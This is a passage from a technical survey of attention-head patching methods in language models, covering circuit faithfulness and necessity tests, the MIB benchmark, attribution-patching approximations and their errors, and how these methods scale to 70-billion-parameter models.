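Only 18 of the 68 components were parts of attention heads, so a separate test on GPT-2 small is more relevant here. Ahmad and colleagues varied how strongly name movers 9.6 and 9.9 contributed and measured the responses of the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven heads responded linearly, and all seven opposed the change. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Heads 10.1 and 10.6, both labelled as backups, didn't measurably respond. Vaidvanathan and colleagues had also found that 10.1's effect barely changed when they corrupted the name movers jointly, but they had found a small response in 10.6. The two studies used different corrupted prompts, which may explain the difference.

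The evidence for a gradual response is stronger than the evidence for a linear one. Curves that pass exactly through the results at the three fitted doses predicted the results at the held-out doses better than straight lines did. The lines also fail outside the natural range, where the response levels off. The main experiment covers a single task with a one-word answer, and 13 of the 81 components had no clear slope. Ahmad and colleagues say they cannot rule out true reserves elsewhere, meaning components that do nothing in the normal model and become active only after an ablation.

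In three of the models, Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the strongest counterweight's response. This does not contradict the role that Rushing and Nanda found for rescaling, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's values instead of deleting them, and a swap need not shrink the residual stream. They suggest that some of the noise in earlier studies arose because each replacement gave a different dose. This is plausible, but they have not tested it on the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used.

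Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base version of each model, with the same prompts, and found that the same counterweights responded in the same way. As they pushed the core well past full reversal, the Gemma neuron's summed contribution on true and false statements rose from −1.02 to 3.79 in the base model and from −2.20 to 3.97 in the instruction-tuned one. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the counterweights restored a larger share of the lost margin in the base model than in the instruction-tuned one. In Llama, two neurons that clearly opposed the verdict after instruction tuning had opposed it only weakly before. Post-training seems to have changed the strength of these connections without creating them.

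The comparison used prompts without a chat template, even for the instruction-tuned models, so it doesn't show what effect the template's extra tokens might have. In some necessity tests on 70-billion-parameter chat models, researchers removed the heads they thought responsible for a behaviour, and the models kept behaving as before. The comparison and the results from GPT-2, Pythia and Chinchilla give a reason not to assume that post-training causes such failures, because base models with a hundredth as many parameters already compensate for missing heads.

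## Testing whether the heads found are the right ones

Patching heads one at a time produces a list of candidates. Researchers also have to test the candidates as a set, because heads compensate for and depend on one another. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for their circuit in GPT-2 small. Faithfulness measures whether the set alone reproduces the behaviour, completeness measures whether the set includes everything the model uses for that behaviour, and minimality measures whether every head in the set matters.

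### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

To measure faithfulness, researchers leave the chosen heads alone, replace the output of every other head, and record how much of the behaviour survives. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives the usual formula:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m(model) is the intact model's average logit difference, m(circuit) is the value when only the circuit keeps its normal outputs, and m(nothing) is the value when no head does. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The score can exceed 1 because some heads outside the circuit may work against the right answer.

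Two of the three terms depend on the values the researcher substitutes for the missing outputs. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit alone has 3. If replacing every head gives a logit difference of 0, faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%. If the replacement values push the model towards the wrong answer and give −2, faithfulness rises to 5/6, or 83%, even though the circuit's logit difference is still 3.

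The choice of replacement values makes a larger difference in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with average values, their 26 heads fell 0.46 short of the model's logit difference of 3.56, which gives their figure of 87%. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues kept the same 26 heads but used values from corrupted prompts, and the shortfall was 1.44. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, so the formula gives (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68, or 61%. The two tests also replaced outputs at different token positions, so the replacement values may not account for the whole gap.

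### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still leave out a backup that the model would use if part of the circuit failed. To test for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model, and compared the results:

incompleteness = |m(circuit without K) − m(model without K)|

If the model can still do the task without the heads in K but the circuit can't, the circuit is missing something. The gap should be small for every K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole groups, such as all the name movers, gave small gaps. A search that built K step by step to make the gap as large as possible found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The subsets with these large gaps mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers usually could not interpret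 them.

The minimality test also removes other heads first, since a backup head may do nothing while the main heads are working. For each head in the circuit, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads such that, once they were removed, removing that head too changed the logit difference. Every head passed, but for some heads the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

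They also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. It fell short of the full model by only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it looks better than the 26-head circuit. Removing random subsets and whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete, but the step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

### Removing the heads

Faithfulness is a test of sufficiency, because it measures what the chosen heads can do without the others. Testing necessity means removing the chosen heads and leaving the others in place. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, call the result "kill":

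kill = (m(model) − m(model without the circuit)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Removing the 26 heads from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 4.75 in the corrupted-prompt experiment, so their kill score is 4.75/3.68, or 1.29. By this measure the heads are more than necessary for the behaviour, although their faithfulness in the same experiment is only 61%.

A high kill score may also come from removing heads that the model needs for almost every task. To check, Vaidyanathan and colleagues remove the same heads while the model does other tasks, and subtract the average damage on those tasks from the damage to the target behaviour. If removal destroys 90% of the target behaviour and an average of 40% of the others, the net score is 0.5. They cap the target effect at 1 and count any improvement on another task as zero damage.

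This correction can change which method looks best. On Qwen3-1.7B, one method that estimates patching effects from gradients matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks. But its net score was negative on three of the five, because it ranked many of the same heads near the top for every task.

### Random heads and new prompts

A fair comparison with random heads should use the same number of heads, from the same layers, with outputs of similar size. The layers should match because a head in the first layer can affect nearly everything after it, while a head in the last layer can affect little besides the logits. Output size should match because replacing a very small output changes little, whatever the replacement, so a comparison with such heads partly tests output size.

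Wessel's study of ABA and ABB patterns controlled for the number of heads patched and the size of the vector added. Gemma 2-2B almost never follows the ABA rule when the prompt contains no examples. Patching in the outputs of 16 of its 208 heads from a prompt with ten examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, while patching random heads from outside the circuit left it below 1%. Wessel also combined the average outputs of the important heads into a single vector, scaled it up and added it to the residual stream on prompts held back for testing, which raised accuracy to 86%. Random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%, so the vector's length can't explain the improvement.

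Held-out prompts guard against choosing heads that happened to score well on one sample. But prompts that change only the names in a sentence template are a fairly weak test. Wu and colleagues found that circuits can differ between templates, so a list of heads can pass on thousands of new prompts and still fail when the wording changes.

### Activations the model would not produce

All these tests assume that a patched model is in a state it could reach without patching. If it isn't, its answer may reveal little about how it normally works.

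The problem is easiest to see when researchers patch only one direction within a component's output, hoping to isolate a single feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose an output has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the right name is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later component uses it. The second is always 0, though later components would respond if it changed.

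In the unpatched model, the first coordinate has no effect on the answer and the second never varies. Patching the whole output from a "Mary" prompt into a "John" prompt changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which leaves the answer the same. Patching only along the diagonal adds 1 to both coordinates and gives (0, 1). This changes the second coordinate and therefore the answer, which makes it look as if the diagonal carries the name.

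Makelov and colleagues argue that subspace patching needs additional evidence, but they don't reject it. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that good explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. They also argued that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Swapping a head's whole output avoids this particular problem, because the head actually produced that output on the other prompt.

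Even then, the combination may be new, since the head's output now sits alongside outputs from a different prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. They prove that some swap will leave the natural region unless that region is a box lined up with the coordinate axes.

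They also built a small network in which an unnatural state gives a misleading result. The network has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if their sum is above zero, and to class B otherwise. The patch adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
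| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch turns both B inputs into A, but the first one changes class through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The average of the two A states gives a sum of exactly 0, so the network would assign it to class B. Replacing activity with an average can therefore change the network's answer as well as remove information.

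A patch that creates an unnatural state can still give the right result about the model's output if moving the state in that direction has no effect on later layers. But a patch that looks harmless on the prompts a researcher tests can change the answer on others, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states are from natural ones and repeating the experiment in different contexts.

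They measured this departure in real models for three methods: adding a difference of averages, rebuilding activity from learned features, and patching a learned subspace. All three moved the model's states away from their natural distribution. None of them swaps a whole head's output, so these measurements don't show how serious the problem is for ordinary head patching. For learned subspaces, penalizing unnatural states during training reduced the departure in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy, provided the penalty was small.

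### Whether the same heads turn up again

A set of heads could pass several of these tests, and another sample of prompts could still produce a different set. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* cites Miller and colleagues (2024) and Méloux and colleagues (2026) as evidence that circuit evaluations vary widely with the ablation method, the type of prompt and the data sample. Shi and colleagues (2024), who developed hypothesis tests for circuits, found that removing all of GPT-2 small's connections did less damage than removing only those of the indirect-object circuit. An ablation score may therefore rise or fall as more connections are removed, which makes it hard to decide which connections belong to a circuit.

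Variation between samples can even reverse a component's apparent role. The shared-task report describes work by Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that some connections seemed to help on one sample from a task and hurt on another. They repeated the estimate on many resamples of the data and dropped connections whose estimated importance kept changing sign.

There may also be no single correct circuit. Grant and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Méloux and colleagues as showing that circuits can be redundant or have combined effects that are hard to enumerate. For example, the 13-head and 26-head circuits in GPT-2 small both reproduce most of the behaviour, and the smaller is part of the larger.

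Wessel's results are more encouraging. As the number of examples in the prompt grew from one to ten, four of the five heads that carried the rule most strongly in Llama 3.1-8B remained in the top five. In Qwen 3-4B, only one of the top five remained, but four of the top ten did. The leading heads had mostly swapped ranks, so reporting only the top five would have made the result look less stable than it was.

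### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Studies that use different models, prompts and ablations are hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore fix all three. Each method ranks a model's components or connections, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the model upwards. It summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

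- CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and a circuit earns extra credit for exceeding the full model's logit difference.
- CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and a circuit loses credit for deviating from the full model in either direction.

One of the best methods in the first results estimates patching effects by averaging gradients between the corrupted and clean inputs. Ranking connections worked better than ranking whole components, and replacing values with those from a matched prompt worked better than other replacements.

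The 2025 shared task added new methods. One group averaged the scores of several existing methods (an ensemble), and Nikankin and colleagues entered their filter for connections with unstable signs. The table gives the lowest CMD for each model-task pair. Random rankings had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.02 (tie) | 0.01 (tie) | 0.03 (gradients) | 0.01 (tie) |
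| Addition and subtraction | – | – | – | 0.00 (gradients) |
| Multiple choice about colours | – | 0.04 (ensemble) | 0.06 (gradients) | 0.09 (gradients) |
| School science, easier questions | – | – | 0.03 (filter) | 0.11 (gradients) |
| School science, harder questions | – | – | – | 0.18 (gradients) |

No method scores best on every model and task, partly because the ensembles were run only on the two smallest models. Llama's circuits match the full model less closely on science questions than on fixed sentence patterns and sums. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reported a gradient method, RelP, that beat the benchmark's original methods on three of the five Llama tasks and came second on the other two.

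MAttr, a method described in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), leads the official leaderboard, which is ranked by CPR. It gives every component a score, keeps a randomly chosen number of the top-scoring ones, replaces the rest, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its answer. As of September 2026, its average CPR across models and tasks was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

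Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and add that CPR gives very little weight to small circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of MAttr's lead on CPR came from exceeding the full model. They compared MAttr with their own method, JuntaLearner, which removes sets of heads together and learns which sets do the most damage. They subtracted each CMD score from 1 and added up the results for all 12 pairs of model and task, so a perfect total would be 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and MAttr 1.0.

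Each method does best on measures close to what it is trained for. MAttr learns which components to keep, and it recovers the behaviour with smaller circuits. JuntaLearner learns which heads to remove and does better on kill and net scores.

Simple patching remains competitive with both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the methods with ordinary noising of one head at a time in a separate experiment on 15 model-task pairs, some of which are also in the benchmark. The averages they used favour small circuits and give no credit above 1.

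| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The benchmark's four trained language models are all base models with at most 8 billion parameters, and every task has a short, known answer. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a method would find the right heads for refusal or deception in a large chat model.

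### What to look for in a claim about heads

*CircuitKIT* reports its tests separately because good results on one need not carry over to another. Which results matter most depends on the claim. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know what happens when the heads are gone, and someone who wants to explain it also needs evidence that the set is complete. For either purpose, a reader should look for:

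- the effect of keeping only these heads and the effect of removing them, with the replacement values stated and preferably a second kind of replacement for comparison;
- the same measurements for several random sets of heads, matched in number, layer and output size;
- results on prompts with different wording, which the researchers did not use to choose the heads;
- the number of heads that reappear when the researchers repeat the search on another sample;
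- the damage to unrelated tasks, since removing heads that the model needs for everything will also stop it from lying or refusing;
- the behaviour itself as well as the logit difference, because a large change in logits may leave the model's answer the same.

Few studies report all of these. If a study has no random comparison and doesn't test the heads on new prompts, its list of heads is best treated as a hypothesis, however high the faithfulness score.

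## From GPT-2 to 70 billion parameters: cost, shortcuts and evidence

Most results so far come from models small enough for researchers to patch every head on hundreds of prompt pairs. A model with 70 billion parameters has many more heads, and each run takes more compute, so researchers often estimate effects or measure only some of them.

### Counting the runs

Measuring one head takes one patched run per prompt pair. GPT-2 small has 12 × 12 = 144 heads, and Llama 3 70B has 80 × 64 = 5,120. To count the connections between heads in different layers, choose two layers and then one head from each:

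connections = layers × (layers − 1) / 2 × (heads per layer)²

GPT-2 small: 66 × 144 = 9,504

Llama 3 70B: 3,160 × 4,096 = 12,943,360

The compute for one run grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and 70 billion is about 565 times GPT-2 small's 124 million. Patching every head once therefore takes 36 times as many runs and about 20,000 times as much compute. Patching every connection once takes about 770,000 times as much compute. Patching the larger model's heads one at a time and averaging over 200 prompt pairs takes just over a million runs.

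Testing each token position separately multiplies the count again. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B for a 1,024-token prompt. The same prompt gives 5.2 million combinations of head and position.

The backward search that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small avoids testing every connection. With two new runs for each sender, five stages in a 70-billion-parameter model would take at most 51,200 runs per prompt pair, compared with about 26 million to test every connection. However, the search tests only connections that lead to heads it has already found.

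### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces thousands of patched runs with a single calculation. Let f(h) be the logit difference when one head's output is h, with later components free to respond. The head's output is h₀ in the run to be patched and h₁ on the other prompt, so the exact effect of patching is f(h₁) − f(h₀). A Taylor expansion writes f(h₁) in terms of quantities measured at h₀. With δ = h₁ − h₀,

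f(h₁) = f(h₀) + δ · gradient + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

The gradient gives the slope of f at h₀ in each direction, and H, the Hessian, describes how those slopes change. Dropping everything after the gradient leaves

estimated effect = δ · gradient

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the gradient for every head in one backward pass. Estimating the effects of all 5,120 heads takes that pass, two forward passes to get h₀ and h₁, and one quick multiplication per head. The gradient from the corrupted run is used to estimate the denoising effect, and the gradient from the clean run is used to estimate the noising effect.

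Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter. A researcher ranks the heads by estimated effect and then patches them exactly, starting from the top. Checking the top 100 heads takes about 100 runs, compared with 5,120 for all of them. This reveals heads whose effects were overestimated, but it misses any important head that was ranked near the bottom.

The outcome must also be differentiable, such as a logit difference or the log probability of a saved response. A judge's verdict on freshly generated text is not differentiable, which limits how researchers can use the shortcut to study sycophancy or other behaviours that show up only over a whole answer.

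### Where the estimate goes wrong

The estimate assumes that the slope at the starting point stays constant up to the new value. It fails badly when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. If only one key changes, the head's attention to that token follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the token's score relative to the others. Suppose s is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the estimate is 0.0025 × −8 = −0.02, which is about 45 times too small.

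AtP\*, the improved method from Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows. Together, these recalculations take less compute than two forward passes.

AtP\* also deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 3 directly and lowers it by 2.7 through later components, for a total of 0.3. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 3 − 2.97 = 0.03, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries one of the opposing effects stops the two from cancelling. This adds 80 backward passes in an 80-layer model. They found the method less useful when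 averaging over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt.

"AtP\*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" tests attribution patching and AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative tested, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. The paper also checks for missed components by patching random subsets of the low-ranked ones and calculating an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be.

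A method can rank components well and still estimate the sizes of their effects poorly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The corrected estimates add the Hessian term from the expansion, either once or in five smaller steps.

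| Task | Model | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Choosing a later year | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Recalling a fact | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Recalling a fact | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction removes most of the error on the first two tasks but very little on factual recall. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Fixing only the nearest nonlinearity, as AtP\* does for queries and keys, therefore leaves much of the error.

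Attribution patching underestimates the effects of some heads, including 4.11, a previous token head in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. Its estimate for 4.11 is too low by a factor of 4.4, and it ranks the head 27th, while exact patching ranks it 7th. The correction moves the head up to 12th.

This correction seems unlikely to save compute for heads. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt for it, while an exact patch takes one forward pass, so a researcher who doubts an estimate can patch the head instead.

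Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components exactly, measure how far off the attribution patching estimates were, and adjust the estimates for the rest. For MLP neurons in models of up to 32 billion parameters, this lowered the average error by 11% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates.

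Their results for heads are mixed. They used errors measured on earlier prompts to correct each head's average effect on new ones. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual recall in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but raised it by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lower average error also didn't reliably improve the list of the ten most important heads.

### Scoring connections and replacing the gradient

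The same approach works for connections. The estimate for a connection is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input. One backward pass gives the gradient at every input, so each of the 12.9 million connections requires only a multiplication.

A flat slope is a problem here too. According to *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), circuits found with plain gradients often lack important intermediate components for this reason. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs:

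estimated effect = δ · average gradient along the path

In the attention example above, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points between −2 and 6 gives 0.111, so the estimate becomes 0.111 × −8 = −0.89, close to the true −0.88. Each point needs another forward and backward pass, but the number of points doesn't depend on the size of the model. However, the points are mixtures of two prompts, so the gradients come from states that ordinary text would not produce. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that averaging gave more faithful circuits than plain gradients on many tasks, although exact patching sometimes did better still.

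Relevance patching, or RelP, takes about as much compute as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from an older method for explaining neural networks. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats some quantities as constants in the backward pass, including the attention weights and the factor that rescales the residual stream. This removes some of the noise that makes gradients unreliable in deep networks. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large on the indirect-object task, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also outperformed attribution patching in the other models tested, which had up to 7 billion parameters, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

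Holding the attention weights constant prevents credit from passing back through a later head's queries and keys, so a head that only influences where later heads attend should score too low. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work largely in this way. A high correlation over all components can hide a few such errors.

### Coarser and narrower experiments

Researchers can also keep exact patching but do less of it, by patching each layer's heads together and then testing individual heads only in the layers with the largest effects. In a model with 80 layers of 64 heads, following up on eight layers takes 80 + 8 × 64 = 592 runs. The risk is that the effects of heads in the same layer may cancel out. In GPT-2 small, for example, layer 10 contains both name mover head 10.0, which favours the right name, and head 10.7, which works against it.

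Kramár and colleagues also tried patching random sets of components. Each component's score is the average effect of the sets that include it minus the average effect of those that don't. This suits large collections of prompts, because every run can use a different pair of prompts. The method assumes that the components' effects roughly add up, so the strong interactions among heads in GPT-2 small are a reason for caution.

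If researchers have a list of candidate heads, they can patch the whole set in one run. The measured effect includes interactions between the heads but doesn't show which heads matter.

Each head's direct effect on the logits takes the least compute to measure. When the final scaling factor is fixed, the logits are a sum of separate contributions, so one ordinary run is enough to calculate this effect for every head. But the result is zero for any head at an earlier position, and it leaves out the influence that heads have through other heads.

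| Method | Cost per prompt pair with 80 layers of 64 heads | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each head | 5,120 patched runs | – |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | Accuracy when later layers respond nonlinearly |
| AtP\* | Up to 2 more forward passes and 80 more backward | Accuracy when the nonlinearity lies further downstream |
| EAP-IG | A forward and backward pass per point on the path | Gradients from real prompts only |
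| RelP | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | Effects on where later heads attend |
| Layers first, then heads in eight layers | 592 patched runs | Heads that cancel within a layer |
| Patching a chosen set | 1 patched run | The role of each member |
| Direct effects | 1 forward pass | Heads that act through other heads |

### Shared keys, linear attention and experts

Newer architectures change which parts a researcher can patch separately. Llama 3 70B uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of query heads share keys and values. Each layer therefore has 64 queries, 64 outputs, 8 keys and 8 values to patch at each position, or 144 items instead of the 256 it would have without sharing.

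TransformerLens, the interpretability library Wessel used, can hide this sharing because it makes a separate copy of the shared key and value matrices for each head. A researcher can then change the key that one head uses without affecting the other heads in its group. This is useful for path patching, but no edit to the original model's weights could have the same effect, because all the heads in the group use the same matrix.

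Some models no longer use standard attention in every layer. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models in Loos and Eberle (2026), *KV-Cache Patching*, uses linear attention in 24 of its 32 layers. These layers combine information from all the tokens so far into a fixed-size state instead of storing a key and a value for each one. A researcher can replace that state but can't isolate the part that came from a single token.

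Mixture-of-experts models keep the attention heads but replace the MLPs with many smaller networks, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. Patching a head can therefore change which experts later process the token. Suppose the router picks the two experts with the highest scores, and the top three scores are 3.0, 2.1 and 2.0. A patch that raises the third score by 0.2 replaces one expert with another, and the layer's output jumps.

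Exact patching includes that jump in the head's effect, but attribution patching misses it because the gradient describes changes too small to alter the router's choice. Researchers could hold the choice of experts fixed and see how much of the effect remains. Patching the experts themselves is harder because an expert the router skipped on one prompt has no output to copy into another. The large models in the next three studies have no experts, so their results don't show how much these problems matter in practice.

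### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues tested whether the methods developed on GPT-2 still worked at 70 billion parameters, using a task that smaller models couldn't do. Given five worked examples, Chinchilla 70B picked the right letter on 68% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter version got 26%, about what guessing would give. It did slightly better when they scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, so it seems to have had some of the knowledge but been unable to match answers to their letters.

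The Chinchilla study first measured each component's direct effect as its contribution to the right answer letter minus its average contribution to all four letters. It averaged these effects over 128 prompts from six topics that Chinchilla handles well. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLPs, less than 1% (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. That total excludes components that consistently work against the right letter.

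When Lieberum and colleagues patched all 45 together from a prompt with a different answer, the model mostly gave that prompt's answer, so the set is close to sufficient for choosing the letter. They didn't report testing whether the model could choose the letter without the set.

Patching the 45 components one at a time showed that their total effects followed their direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later layers may reduce logits that are too strong. Head 18 in layer 24 had a far larger total effect than direct effect, so a search by direct effect could easily have missed it. The head carries information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where other heads use it to find the matching letter.

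Correct letter heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy that label. Lieberum and colleagues compressed these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions with no loss of performance. They suspected that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts.

- Changing the punctuation between the options, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
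- With random capital letters as labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla itself did badly on these prompts.

The heads appear to use both an item's position and the particular letters A to D. Finding the heads was easier than explaining them, as in GPT-2 small. The study shows that exact patching can work at 70 billion parameters, at least in a pretrained model that answers with a single letter.

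### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, applied causal mediation analysis to pretrained models of 6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten examples of a simple task, such as giving a word's opposite, followed by a new word. To corrupt a prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that the pairs no longer followed a consistent rule.

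Todd and colleagues ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task, and measured the rise in the probability of the right answer. This rise is an indirect effect in the denoising sense. They averaged it over many tasks to rank the heads, then added up the top heads' average outputs on one task and called the sum a function vector.

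They tested each function vector on prompts with a new word and no examples, adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model | Heads in all | Heads used | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6B | 448 | 10 | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 2,816 | 50 | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 8.2% | 83.8% |

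These figures cover only words that the model gets right when shown ten examples. The choice of heads matters, because adding the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream at that layer raised accuracy to just 9.5%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. For example, after "When I think of the word" followed by a word, GPT-J produced that word's opposite 68% of the time with the vector and almost never without it.

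The largest effects of single heads were slightly smaller in the bigger models, which fits the idea that larger models spread a task over more heads. The number of heads used is not separate evidence for this, because Todd and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at about 10 heads in GPT-J and then scaled that number for the other models roughly in proportion to their total heads. The experiment also tests only whether these heads' outputs are sufficient, so Llama 2 70B might still do the tasks with all 100 heads removed.

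### The same roles in different heads

Results from GPT-2 are of little use for understanding larger models if every model solves a task in its own way. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The developers of Pythia trained all these models on the same data and saved copies throughout training. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of a model's performance on each of four simple tasks. They used path patching to check what the heads in the indirect-object circuit did.

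Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after about 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 stopped predicting the next item in a sequence just as head 11.0 took on that role. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable.

During training, the steps of the indirect-object circuit lasted much longer than the heads that performed them. Name movers, S-inhibition heads and heads that suppress repeated words appeared in every model from 160 million parameters up. For each step of the circuit, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of corrupting the expected heads by the effect of corrupting all the heads that could have contributed. The result was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, throughout training and in all the sizes they tested. The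 circuits differed slightly; for example, the smallest had no duplicate token heads.

Circuits also tended to contain more components in larger models, with a correlation between circuit size and model size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. Circuit components were more stable during training in the larger models, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a list of heads.

A researcher can therefore look for the same kinds of head in a larger model, but has to search again to find which heads they are. This evidence covers one family of models, on tasks that even small models can do. Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because of the compute required, and they expect that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions. Other results, including the weak agreement between noising and denoising in GPT-2 XL, suggest less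 consistency in larger models.

### The largest models and who can study them

Published studies of individual heads now cover models of about 70 billion parameters, including Chinchilla, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Wessel describes Llama 3.1 70B as the main model in the original study of heads that follow ABA and ABB patterns. Researchers have also searched for heads behind lying and sycophancy in chat models of about this size.

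Hardware requirements rise steeply with model size. Wessel studied a 2-billion-parameter model on a laptop with 36 GB of memory and models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on a single GPU. In the same 16-bit format, the weights alone of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 GB. Attribution patching needs more memory than an ordinary run because the backward pass uses activations saved from the forward pass.

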